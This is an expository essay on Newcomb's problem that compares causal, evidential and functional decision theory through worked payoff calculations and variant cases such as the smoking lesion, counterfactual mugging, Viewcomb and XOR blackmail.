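# Newcomb-style cases against one-boxing and functional decision theory

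## What are Newcomb's problem, one-boxing and functional decision theory?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which act a rational agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires. It is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and philosophers have argued about it since 1969. A predictor who is very good at forecasting people's choices has put either a million dollars or nothing into a closed box. She put the million there only if she expected the agent to leave behind another $1,000 that is in plain view. One-boxing means taking only the closed box, and two-boxing means taking both the box and the $1,000.

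Functional decision theory (FDT) is a fairly recent theory on which one-boxing is right. Its critics have responded mostly with variants of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into the box, holds a blackmail letter, or faces a predictor who never thought about her. They argue that FDT's recommendations in these cases are bad. Whether a case succeeds often depends on small details of the rules and the numbers, so the original problem is worth working through carefully.

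*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced the problem in print. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave a classic treatment of causal and evidential decision theory, the two older theories, in 1978. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out the newer theory at length, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, argues for it.

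### The problem and its numbers

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor has been right in 99% of her past forecasts of this kind. She filled box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has since left, and nothing the agent does now can change what box B holds. The agent knows all of this. Dollars stand for utility throughout, so a gain of $2,000 matters twice as much to the agent as a gain of $1,000.

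If box B is full, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,001,000. If it is empty, one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000.

One-boxers argue from the track record, since nearly everyone who takes only box B gets $1 million and nearly everyone who takes both boxes gets $1,000. Two-boxers reply that the contents of box B are already fixed, so taking box A as well adds $1,000 in either case. Nozick presented the puzzle as a conflict between these two arguments. He remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly over what it is. Philosophers are still roughly split. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

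The one-boxer's argument needs a predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, rather than one that is 99% accurate. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r, whichever way the agent chooses. One-boxing then averages $1,000,000 × r, and two-boxing averages $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r, so one-boxing has the higher average whenever r exceeds 0.5005. The threshold is this low because the closed box may hold a thousand times as much as the open one.

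### Three ways to compute the value of an act

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and FDT all maximise expected utility. They go through the acts open to them, work out how good the result of each would be on average, and take the best. They disagree about which probabilities belong in the average. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the three rules in matching notation, slightly simplified here:

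```
EDT:   U(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)
CDT:   U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(a, s)
FDT:   U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)
```

In these formulas, a is an act the agent might choose, and s is a state of the world she is unsure about (here, whether box B is full or empty). Σ means a sum over all the states. P stands for her degrees of belief, u(a, s) for the utility of the outcome that a and s jointly produce, and U(a) for the expected utility of the act. The vertical bar means "given". Act is a variable for what she physically does. G is a graph whose arrows show what she thinks depends on what. Her decision function is the procedure that turns her beliefs and goals into a choice, and FDT(P, G) is a variable for its output when it runs on P and G.

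The do operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, marks an intervention. The agent imagines setting one variable in the graph directly. She cuts the arrows that lead into that variable, updates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

An EDT agent performs no intervention. She conditions on the act, which is to say that she treats it as a piece of news and asks what else the news makes likely. Given that she one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full. Given that she two-boxes, it is 1% likely to be full. So her sums are:

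- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first of these sums at one point.) But an agent who is already certain that she will two-box cannot evaluate one-boxing, because probabilities conditional on an impossible event are undefined, so she two-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, since it makes the agent's choice depend on what she already believed about herself.

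A CDT agent evaluates an act by intervening on it in her causal graph. In that graph, arrows run from her predisposition to both her act and the forecast, and from the forecast to box B. When she supposes that she one-boxes, she cuts the arrow into Act and sets Act directly. Box B is not downstream of Act, so the probability p that it is full does not change. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p. An act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some, so the CDT agent concludes that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

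The predictor can follow this reasoning as easily as she can, so a CDT agent who knows she reasons this way should put p at about 0.01. One-boxing is then worth about $10,000 to her and two-boxing about $11,000. She takes both boxes and nearly always leaves with $1,000. Afterwards, she says that she would have had nothing if she had left box A behind.

According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Gibbard and Harper traced the disagreement between EDT and CDT to two kinds of probability. The EDT agent uses the probability that the box is full given that she one-boxes, while the CDT agent uses the probability of the subjunctive conditional "if I were to one-box, the box would be full".

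An FDT agent also reasons with subjunctive conditionals and intervenes, but she sets the output of her decision function instead of her physical act. Levinstein and Soares summarize this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." In her graph, her act and the predictor's forecast are downstream of that output. Setting it to "one-box" makes her take one box and puts the chance of a full box at 0.99, while setting it to "two-box" puts the chance at 0.01. Her sums therefore match the EDT agent's.

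| Theory | Chance that B is full, supposing one-boxing | Chance that B is full, supposing two-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | p | p | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| FDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent would not switch to two-boxing for the extra $1,000, even though she knows that she one-boxes and is therefore 99% sure that the million is there. She would evaluate switching like any other option, by supposing that her decision function outputs "two-box". Under that supposition, the predictor foresaw the switch and the box is probably empty. When she imagines deciding differently, she imagines that an accurate forecast would have been different too, but she does not think that her choice sends a signal back in time.

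### Subjunctive dependence

The contentious part is the arrow from the decision function to a forecast that the predictor made yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be confident that the other shows the same number, because both compute the same sum, even though neither machine affects the other. The two may differ in design, and the inference is a little weaker if one of them may have a fault.

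Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on its output both causally and subjunctively, since a different output would have led to a different note. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

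On this view, a good predictor is like the second calculator. She has a model of the agent, perhaps a mental picture or a simulation, and it is accurate because it reproduces what the agent's decision function does. FDT can then be defined by analogy with CDT. When comparing her options, a CDT agent lets only the causal effects of her act vary, while an FDT agent lets everything vary that subjunctively depends on her decision function's output.

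The relation is easiest to see in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which has no predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They reason in the same way and know it. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An FDT agent cooperates, because she takes her decision to settle what the same reasoning concludes in both rooms. An EDT agent also cooperates, because her cooperating is evidence that her twin will too. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are fundamentally the same.

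This relation gives defenders of FDT an answer to the dominance argument. Saying that two-boxing is $1,000 better "whatever the box holds" means varying the act while holding the forecast fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a sound calculator, asked for 6288 + 1048, displays 3159 while the true sum remains 7336. They add that each way of supposing an act has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot be used to decide between the theories. I think that is right as far as it goes, but a two-boxer can fairly answer that the forecast really is fixed by the time she chooses. The calculator comparison also raises a problem for FDT. A function that in fact outputs "one-box" could not have output anything else, so the agent must reason from a logical impossibility, a *counterpossible*, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no settled theory of how to do this.

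### The smoking lesion: why FDT is not EDT

So far, the EDT agent and the FDT agent make the same choices and receive the same amount of money. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) note in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that Newcomb's problem therefore cannot show what is wrong with EDT, even if something is. The smoking lesion is the case usually used to distinguish the two theories.

In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both smoking and a fatal lung cancer, so the two are correlated even though smoking does not cause the cancer. People with the lesion love to smoke, and 99% of them get the cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

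Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an EDT agent can reuse her calculation from Newcomb's problem with the labels changed. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion and abstaining a sure sign of its absence, then abstaining is worth $990,000 to her and smoking $11,000. She therefore abstains, giving up $1,000 for good news about a lesion she already has or lacks. A CDT agent smokes because smoking doesn't change her chance of cancer.

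The FDT agent smokes too. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of her contains a second instance of her decision function, or something close to one, but the lesion contains none because it doesn't compute anything about her choice. In the detailed version of the case, the lesion affects her choice through her desires, so she may be running either of two decision functions, one for people who like smoking and one for people who do not, without knowing which. Let k be the chance that she has the lesion. Setting the function for people who like smoking to "smoke" changes neither k nor the risk of cancer, and it adds $1,000 in the cases where that function controls her act. The expected gain from smoking is therefore k × $1,000.

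Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently one-box and smoke, because in both problems something outside the agent's control settles whether she gets the million, and she then decides about a sure thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by imagining a CDT agent who can bind herself to one-box before the predictor forecasts her choice, and to abstain from smoking before the cancer spreads. She would gladly accept the first offer, which raises her chance of a million, and turn down the second, which would not improve her health. So the problems differ in some way that matters even to a CDT agent.

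The smoking lesion is weak evidence against EDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. An agent who notices her own craving for a cigarette already has the bad news, so she learns nothing more from lighting it; philosophers call this the tickle defence. And if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers replace it with a blackmail case, but it still illustrates clearly how the rules differ.

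### Policies and observations

Another defence of one-boxing is that, before the predictor makes her forecast, it pays to be a person who will one-box. Perhaps a rational agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start. This idea is different from subjunctive dependence, though writers often don't distinguish the two clearly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) lists them as separate insights, called "policy selection" and "logical counterfactuals".

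A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. Its ex ante value is its expected utility, computed before she observes anything. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, directs the agent to follow the policy with the highest ex ante value. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f like this:

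```
EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)
```

E is a possible history of the world, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements policy f. For each policy, the agent adds up M(f, E) × U(E) over all histories, and she chooses the policy with the highest total before any input arrives. When an input X arrives, she does what that policy assigns to X.

Dai's own example, counterfactual mugging, has a predictor toss a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. If his predictions are perfect, the policy of paying has an expected value before the toss of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has a value of zero. Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying just costs her $100. A UDT agent still pays. According to the reference page *Updateless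 Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents refuse at that point, although they would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand.

An agent can accept either idea without the other. Suppose she judges whole policies but counts only causal effects, and first considers Newcomb's problem after the predictor has left. She has nothing to observe before choosing, so her policies are just the two acts. Neither act causes the box to be full, so she two-boxes. Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, timeless decision theory, combined the ideas the other way. It counted logical dependence but had the agent condition on what she saw. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from the institute where he and Soares worked, calls this conditioning a mistake. An agent who follows timeless decision theory one-boxes when the box is closed, but in counterfactual mugging she sees heads, leaves the tails branch out of her calculation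 and keeps her $100. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also treats whether to set observations aside as a separate choice that anyone formalising FDT has to make.

Yudkowsky and Soares have an FDT agent respond to an observation by changing the node on which she intervenes. CDT and EDT agents instead condition on it: they discard the possibilities that it rules out and compare acts within the rest. The FDT agent's graph has one node for what her function outputs on seeing heads and another for what it outputs on seeing tails. Having seen heads, she intervenes on the heads node. The payment on heads and the forecast on which the $10,000 depends are both downstream of that node. She therefore includes both branches in her calculation and pays, giving weight to the tails branch even though she knows it did not occur.

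This form of FDT differs slightly from UDT because the agent picks an output for one observation at a time instead of choosing a whole policy at once. Dai's first version of UDT also worked this way, and he later revised it. The difference matters when copies of an agent receive different inputs and have to coordinate. Each copy may choose well given what the others do, yet together they may miss the best joint plan, as commenters discuss under *UDT1.01*. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too prefer the version with whole policies, and that it gives the same answers for the problems in their paper.

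## Which cases count against one-boxing when the box is closed?

An agent in front of a closed box has observed nothing that bears on its contents, so disagreements about policies and observations don't yet matter. EDT and FDT agents both one-box, leaving the $1,000 behind. Some of the two-boxers' arguments apply to both, but the more effective ones apply only to agents who one-box because it would be good news, as EDT agents do.

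### Dominance and the informed friend

The simplest argument is from dominance, since taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the closed box holds. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* traces this to the more general principle that nobody should choose an act she knows would leave her worse off than some identifiable alternative. But *Why Take Both Boxes?*, by Spencer and Wells, offers counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and argues for two-boxing from a principle about maximising actual value instead.

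In another version of the argument, the agent has a friend who has looked inside the closed box. If the friend sees the million, she hopes the agent will take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. If she sees nothing, she hopes for the same, because $1,000 is better than nothing. Since the agent knows in advance what the friend would advise, she doesn't need to hear the advice, or even to have such a friend.

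Wolfgang Schwarz finds this argument persuasive in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, a post in his series on Arif Ahmed's book defending EDT, *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He calls the principle behind the argument General Preference Reflection. On this principle, an agent who prefers A to B given each possible answer to some question, here what the box holds, should also prefer A to B before she knows the answer. He adds a special version, on which an agent who knows that A is better in light of all the facts should prefer A.

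An agent who violates the general principle can have trouble carrying out her plans. Suppose she registers her choice, learns what is in the box, and can then switch for a small fee. At the start, an EDT agent most wants to take one box and not switch. Once she knows the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so she pays the fee and takes both boxes.

An evidential one-boxer can reply that the friend's report changes the problem. Before the agent hears from the friend, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, but afterwards it is no evidence about the contents. The friend's preference suits someone who has looked in the box, which the agent has not done. Schwarz grants that the principle fails if "prefers A" just means "would be happier to learn that she does A". He uses it to mean that she regards A as the better choice, and he thinks the principle is highly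 plausible on that reading. An EDT agent does not distinguish the two readings, so the two sides are mostly repeating their original disagreement.

Ahmed therefore looks for a counterexample that would persuade someone who doesn't already accept EDT. A soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink the day before a battle. Armour would greatly improve his chances of survival, so he should buy it. Suppose a time-traveller tells him whether he will survive. Ahmed says armour is a waste of money if the soldier is going to die and unnecessary if he is going to live. So he would prefer drink whatever he was told, and General Preference Reflection implies that he should prefer it now, which is absurd.

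Schwarz denies that the soldier should prefer drink to armour whether he learns that he will live or die. If the soldier learns that he will die and decides to go without armour, he should think it likely that he will die from a blow that armour would have stopped, and so regard his decision as a mistake. If he learns that he will live and expects to wear armour, he should think that the armour may well be what saves him. Schwarz expects people to divide over this case as they do over Newcomb's problem. If so, Ahmed's counterexample would work only for people who already one-box. Schwarz also admits that he has no proof that CDT always satisfies the principle. The friend's advice still counts somewhat against EDT, because an EDT agent already knows that she would take it if she heard it.

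### Why aren't the two-boxers rich?

One-boxers usually reply that they end up with more money. Brian Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) quotes a version of this argument by Ahmed and Huw Price, who conclude that because one-boxing has a higher average return, a CDT agent knowingly takes the option that foreseeably does worse.

David Lewis, a committed two-boxer, answered this argument in his 1981 paper "Why Ain'cha Rich?", named after the one-boxers' taunt. He argued that the predictor rewards irrationality, because she hands out the reward before anyone chooses and gives it to people she expects to choose badly. Gibbard and Harper had given this response in 1978.

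In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz explains the reply by comparing what each person could have had. The one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, so she took the smaller sum. The two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 took the larger sum, because he would have got nothing by one-boxing. Schwarz adds that first-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket to become rich.

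Ian Wells gives a closer parallel in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. In his Bluecomb case, an observer looks at the agent and puts a million in the closed box if he judges that she has blue eyes. A blue-eyed agent who gives up the $1,000 every month still makes about a million a month, while a green-eyed agent who always takes both boxes makes about $1,000. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan and fills the box for people with a certain neural property. One-boxers tend to have the property and two-boxers tend to lack it, so he thinks the difference in their wealth reflects their opportunities rather than the quality of their choices.

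The parallel is imperfect. The blue-eyed agent knows the colour of her eyes before she chooses, so taking one box gives her no further news about it, and Wells himself points out that an EDT agent would take both boxes in Bluecomb. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, forecasts the very choice that the agent is making. In the words of Yudkowsky and Soares, "Newcomb's problem doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers." (Whether that makes it a fair problem is a further dispute.)

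Ahmed uses Frankfurt cases, from the literature on free will, to attack the appeal to opportunities. In these cases, an agent does something of her own accord, but someone who can foresee her choices would have stepped in if she had been about to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who denies that this agent has certain opportunities must also reject the explanation that two-boxers are poor because they lacked opportunity.

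Schwarz thinks neither side can win the argument about who ends up richer without assuming its own theory. The comparison matters only if everyone faces the same choice, and people disagree about what counts as the same choice. Schwarz holds fixed everything outside the agent's control, including the contents of the box, and on that basis two-boxers always do $1,000 better. One-boxers do better if agents are grouped by what they know when they choose, as Ahmed groups them. Schwarz admits he has no independent justification for his grouping, and says Ahmed has none for his.

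### Cases in which evidential agents end up poorer

According to Wells, Lewis looked for a case that would turn the taunt against one-boxers and decided there was none. If an EDT agent were certain that the predictor had richly rewarded people who make a supposedly irrational choice, that choice would be good news, and she would make it. Later writers have tried to avoid this problem by having her learn something first or by giving her a sequence of choices.

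Frank Arntzenius described a betting case in 2008. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If an EDT agent hears that she will win, she prefers winning $2 to winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. Either way, she bets on the Red Sox, and she loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius's CDT agent always bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

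Ahmed and Price answer that no single point of view supports this criticism. Before she hears from the predictor, an EDT agent expects the Red Sox bet to do worse, but she would not make it then. Once she has heard, she makes the bet and rightly expects it to do better, because among people who know they will win, those who back the Red Sox get $2 and those who back the Yankees get $1. Wells accepts this answer and adds a difficulty for Arntzenius's CDT agent. If she learns she will lose and is confident that she will back the Yankees, she should conclude that the Red Sox will win, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. So she cannot count on always backing the Yankees. Schwarz objects to Ahmed and Price's answer, saying that judging a decision rule by its expected return given what the agent knows when she chooses is just judging it by EDT.

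#### Paying not to look

An EDT agent can sometimes foresee that information will lead her to make a choice she now regrets. Wells illustrates this with Viewcomb, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside the closed box before choosing. Looking is free, but she has to pay to choose without looking. The predictor forecasts only whether she will take one box or two.

An EDT agent knows that if she looks she will take both boxes, whatever she sees. Two-boxing is evidence that the predictor left the box empty, so she treats looking as bad news. If she doesn't look, she will take one box, which is evidence that the box is full. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000 if she doesn't, so she will pay up to $799,000 not to look. With the 99% predictor of the original problem, she will pay up to $979,000.

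This conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that a rational agent never does worse in expectation by collecting free evidence before deciding. But EDT agents still end up richer than CDT agents. After paying a small fee, an EDT agent averages nearly $900,000, while a CDT agent looks, takes both boxes and averages $101,000. An agent who looks and takes one box anyway ends up richest, but Wells calls that choice insane.

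Isaacs and Levinstein don't regard such payments as the worst problem for EDT. The agent pays because her later self will make a choice that she disapproves of now, and she can't commit herself to one-boxing. If she could commit for free, she would do that instead.

#### Wells's coin toss

Wells uses the same mechanism to build a case in which the EDT agent does end up worse off. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000 into a box. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is foolish because it gets her nothing extra. On average, an agent gains $1,000 by taking the box for free and loses $2,000 by paying for it.

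Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the distributor has filled the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it. If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it holds the invoice and he expects her to buy, he turns the light off. In the other two situations, he tosses a coin to decide. The agent can look at the light for free, or she can pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

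Suppose that the predictor is perfect and the light is on. If the agent buys, the predictor foresaw it, and the light can then be on only if the box holds the cheque, so buying is worth a certain $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the predictor foresaw that, and the chance of a cheque is two in three. Taking the box is then worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. If the light is off and she takes the box for free, it certainly holds the invoice, and she loses $4,000. If she buys, the chance of a cheque is one in three, so buying is worth 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000, or about −$3,667. The EDT agent therefore buys whether the light is on or off.

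| | Value if the light is on | Value if the light is off | Value before looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box for $3,000 | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take the box for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

Buying looks better in each of the first two columns and much worse in the third, because the light is on only a quarter of the time for people who buy and three-quarters of the time for people who take the box for free. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It is also why General Preference Reflection fails when preferring an option means regarding it as better news.

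The EDT agent can foresee all this at the start. If she looks, she will buy the box and lose $2,000 on average. If she pays $2,000 not to look, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so she pays. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. Wells also considers a predictor who is right 99% of the time. On his rounded figures, buying the box is worth $2,900 when the light is on and −$3,700 when it is off, while taking it for free is worth $2,700 and −$3,900, so the EDT agent does the same.

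A coin settles what is in the box, so everyone has the same chance of the cheque, and EDT agents can't blame unequal opportunities as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. Wells therefore offers two-boxers a taunt, "when it's fair, why ya poor?" One objection is that EDT agents lose only because they can't bind themselves in advance to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that CDT agents can't bind themselves either and still make money, so this inability doesn't explain the difference.

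Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* that Wells has not described a decision problem in which EDT agents do worse. He extracts four possible problems from the example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. He also claims that in another case, EDT and CDT agents have the same opportunities and the CDT agents end up poorer. As Weatherson summarises the central complaint, the EDT and CDT agents in Wells's example aren't in equivalent situations. At the first stage, each expects to follow their own theory later, so they have different evidence about something that matters to their present decision.

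Weatherson points out that this complaint would also undermine the argument from money in Newcomb's problem. There, the CDT agent believes she is looking at an empty box and the EDT agent believes she is looking at a full one, so they differ in evidence too. An evidential one-boxer who uses Ahmed's complaint against Wells therefore has to stop asking two-boxers why they aren't rich. This seems a serious loss, because the money was her main argument.

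Weatherson also offers a case that avoids the complaint. A fair coin lands where the agent can see it and the predictor can't. She announces "up" or "down", and the predictor, who has already forecast her plan for heads and for tails, guesses how the coin landed. He wants to be right. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are these:

| Coin and announcement | He guesses heads | He guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
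| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

On heads, every agent announces "up". On tails, an EDT agent compares the two outcomes in which the forecast is right. If she announces "up" as he expected, he learns nothing from it and guesses at random, so she averages 34. If she announces "down" as he expected, he correctly infers tails and she gets 44. She therefore announces "down", and her average over the whole game is 42, the average of 40 on heads and 44 on tails.

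Causal decision theorists disagree about what to do on tails, because neither announcement is better under both forecasts. On Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT, the agent adds up what each announcement would pay under the two forecasts. "Up" totals 34 + 40 = 74 and "down" totals 22 + 44 = 66, so she announces "up". She therefore makes the same announcement on heads and tails, the predictor always has to guess at random, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

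Weatherson does not conclude that Gallow is right. The payoff of 400 arises only on heads, and neither agent considers it when deciding what to do on tails, yet the EDT agent would come out ahead if it were below 60. He takes this to show that defenders of EDT can't coherently appeal to who ends up richer, but he leaves open whether defenders of FDT can.

### The XOR blackmail letter

Wells's agent pays to prevent a mistake she foresees making. In a case Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015, an EDT agent instead hands over money after the relevant facts are settled, and no later decision depends on the payment.

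A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He also forecasts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these is true:

- the house has no termites, and she would pay
- the house has termites, and she would refuse

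The letter includes this rule, and she knows that he follows it. The name comes from "exclusive or" (XOR), a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

Suppose that the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent has received the letter. If she pays, the house must be free of termites, and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays. She would pay an imperfect predictor too. If he is wrong 1% of the time and one house in ten has termites, her expected loss after the letter arrives is about $2,100 if she pays and about $917,000 if she refuses.

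But paying has no effect on whether a house has termites. Suppose 100 of 1,000 homeowners have termites and the predictor is perfect. If all 1,000 would pay, he writes to the 900 with sound houses and collects $900,000, while the other 100 have termites but get no letter. If all 1,000 would refuse, he writes to the 100 with termites and collects nothing. Either way 100 houses are damaged, so the average cost is $100,900 for homeowners who would pay and $100,000 for those who would refuse.

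A CDT agent refuses to pay, because paying would cost her $1,000 and wouldn't change the chance of termites, whatever she thinks that chance is after reading the letter. An FDT agent also refuses, but she considers what would happen if her decision function gave the output "pay" on receiving such a letter. The predictor would make a different forecast and write to her in different circumstances, but the chance of termites would still be one in ten. Being someone who pays would therefore only lose her $1,000 whenever her house has no termites.

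The EDT agent pays because of a correlation that comes entirely from the predictor's choice of whom to write to. Before he writes, a homeowner's willingness to pay is unrelated to the state of her house. But among people who have received the letter, those who pay all have sound houses and those who refuse all have termites. If we compare agents only with others who know the same things, as Ahmed does in Newcomb's problem, the payers are much better off. This case therefore counts against that method of comparison as well as against EDT.

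Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because its followers act to get good news instead of good results. Isaacs and Levinstein think the letter supports this charge and that another case, Torture, supports it better. John's captors toss a coin in secret and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if it landed heads. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round, and then he loses his memory of the round. He knows that he always makes the same decision when he sees red.

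If John does not pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, either seeing red because he rigged the light after a red in the first round, or seeing a genuine red after a green. His confidence that he faces torture is therefore somewhere between 50% and 90%, so an EDT agent who cares enough about torture pays the dollar. CDT and FDT agents keep it, because the coin does not depend on John's decision. The case does not need an exotic predictor, but it does depend on how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one view of such reasoning, paying would not lower John's confidence that he faces torture.

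### The tickle defence and the position of FDT

The best-known reply on behalf of EDT is the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. In its general form, it assumes that a hidden condition influences a person's choice only through desires and beliefs, such as the smoker's craving, that she can notice before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the condition.

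Eells's defence may also undermine the case for one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box according to inclinations that the agent can notice, she already has the evidence, and taking one box gives her no more. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent who follows the version of EDT based on this defence smokes in the lesion case but two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. To keep one-boxing, an EDT agent has to suppose that the prediction tracks her decision more closely than any feeling she can detect beforehand does. But Wells can put the same kind of predictor into his coin-toss case, and then she pays $2,000 not to look at the light.

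The tickle defence helps EDT even less in the case of the letter, because termites don't influence the homeowner's choice and so produce no craving for her to notice. Paying would stop being good news only if she already knew what the predictor had forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly distinguish the smoking lesion, where the defence can help EDT, from problems where EDT fails for similar reasons but the defence doesn't help.

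An FDT agent doesn't need the defence in any of these cases. As Isaacs and Levinstein point out, she never values an act merely because it would be good news. In Wells's coin toss, buying the box costs her $3,000 whenever she does it, and no output of her decision function changes what the box holds, so she looks at the light and never buys. In Weatherson's game, she compares whole plans, including what happens on heads, and announces "up" both times.

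| Average result | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells's coin toss | −$1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Weatherson's game | 42 | 127 (Gallow's version) | 127 |
| The letter, with termites in one house in ten | −$100,900 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |

Dominance and Lewis's reply apply to FDT, since an FDT agent leaves $1,000 behind even though the contents of the box are settled. Once the informed friend reports what is in the box, an EDT agent agrees with the friend and takes both boxes, but an FDT agent who learns that the box is full still takes only that box. Because her preference doesn't change, she avoids the EDT agent's conflict with her later self and has no reason to pay to avoid looking. Yudkowsky and Soares count it in FDT's favour that its followers never assign negative value to information. But to stay consistent, an FDT agent must refuse an extra $1,000 even when she is certain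 that the million is there.

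## Should you leave money you can see, or refuse a threat already made?

In 2006, Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see the $1,000 in box A and whether box B holds $1,000,000. The predictor filled box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave box A. An agent who sees both boxes full can take both and get $1,001,000, or leave box A and get $1,000,000.

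CDT agents take both boxes, as they do when box B is closed. EDT agents now take both too, because they can see into box B and leaving the $1,000 gives them no new evidence about its contents. FDT agents leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people think taking both boxes is rational here, but argue that this view is wrong.

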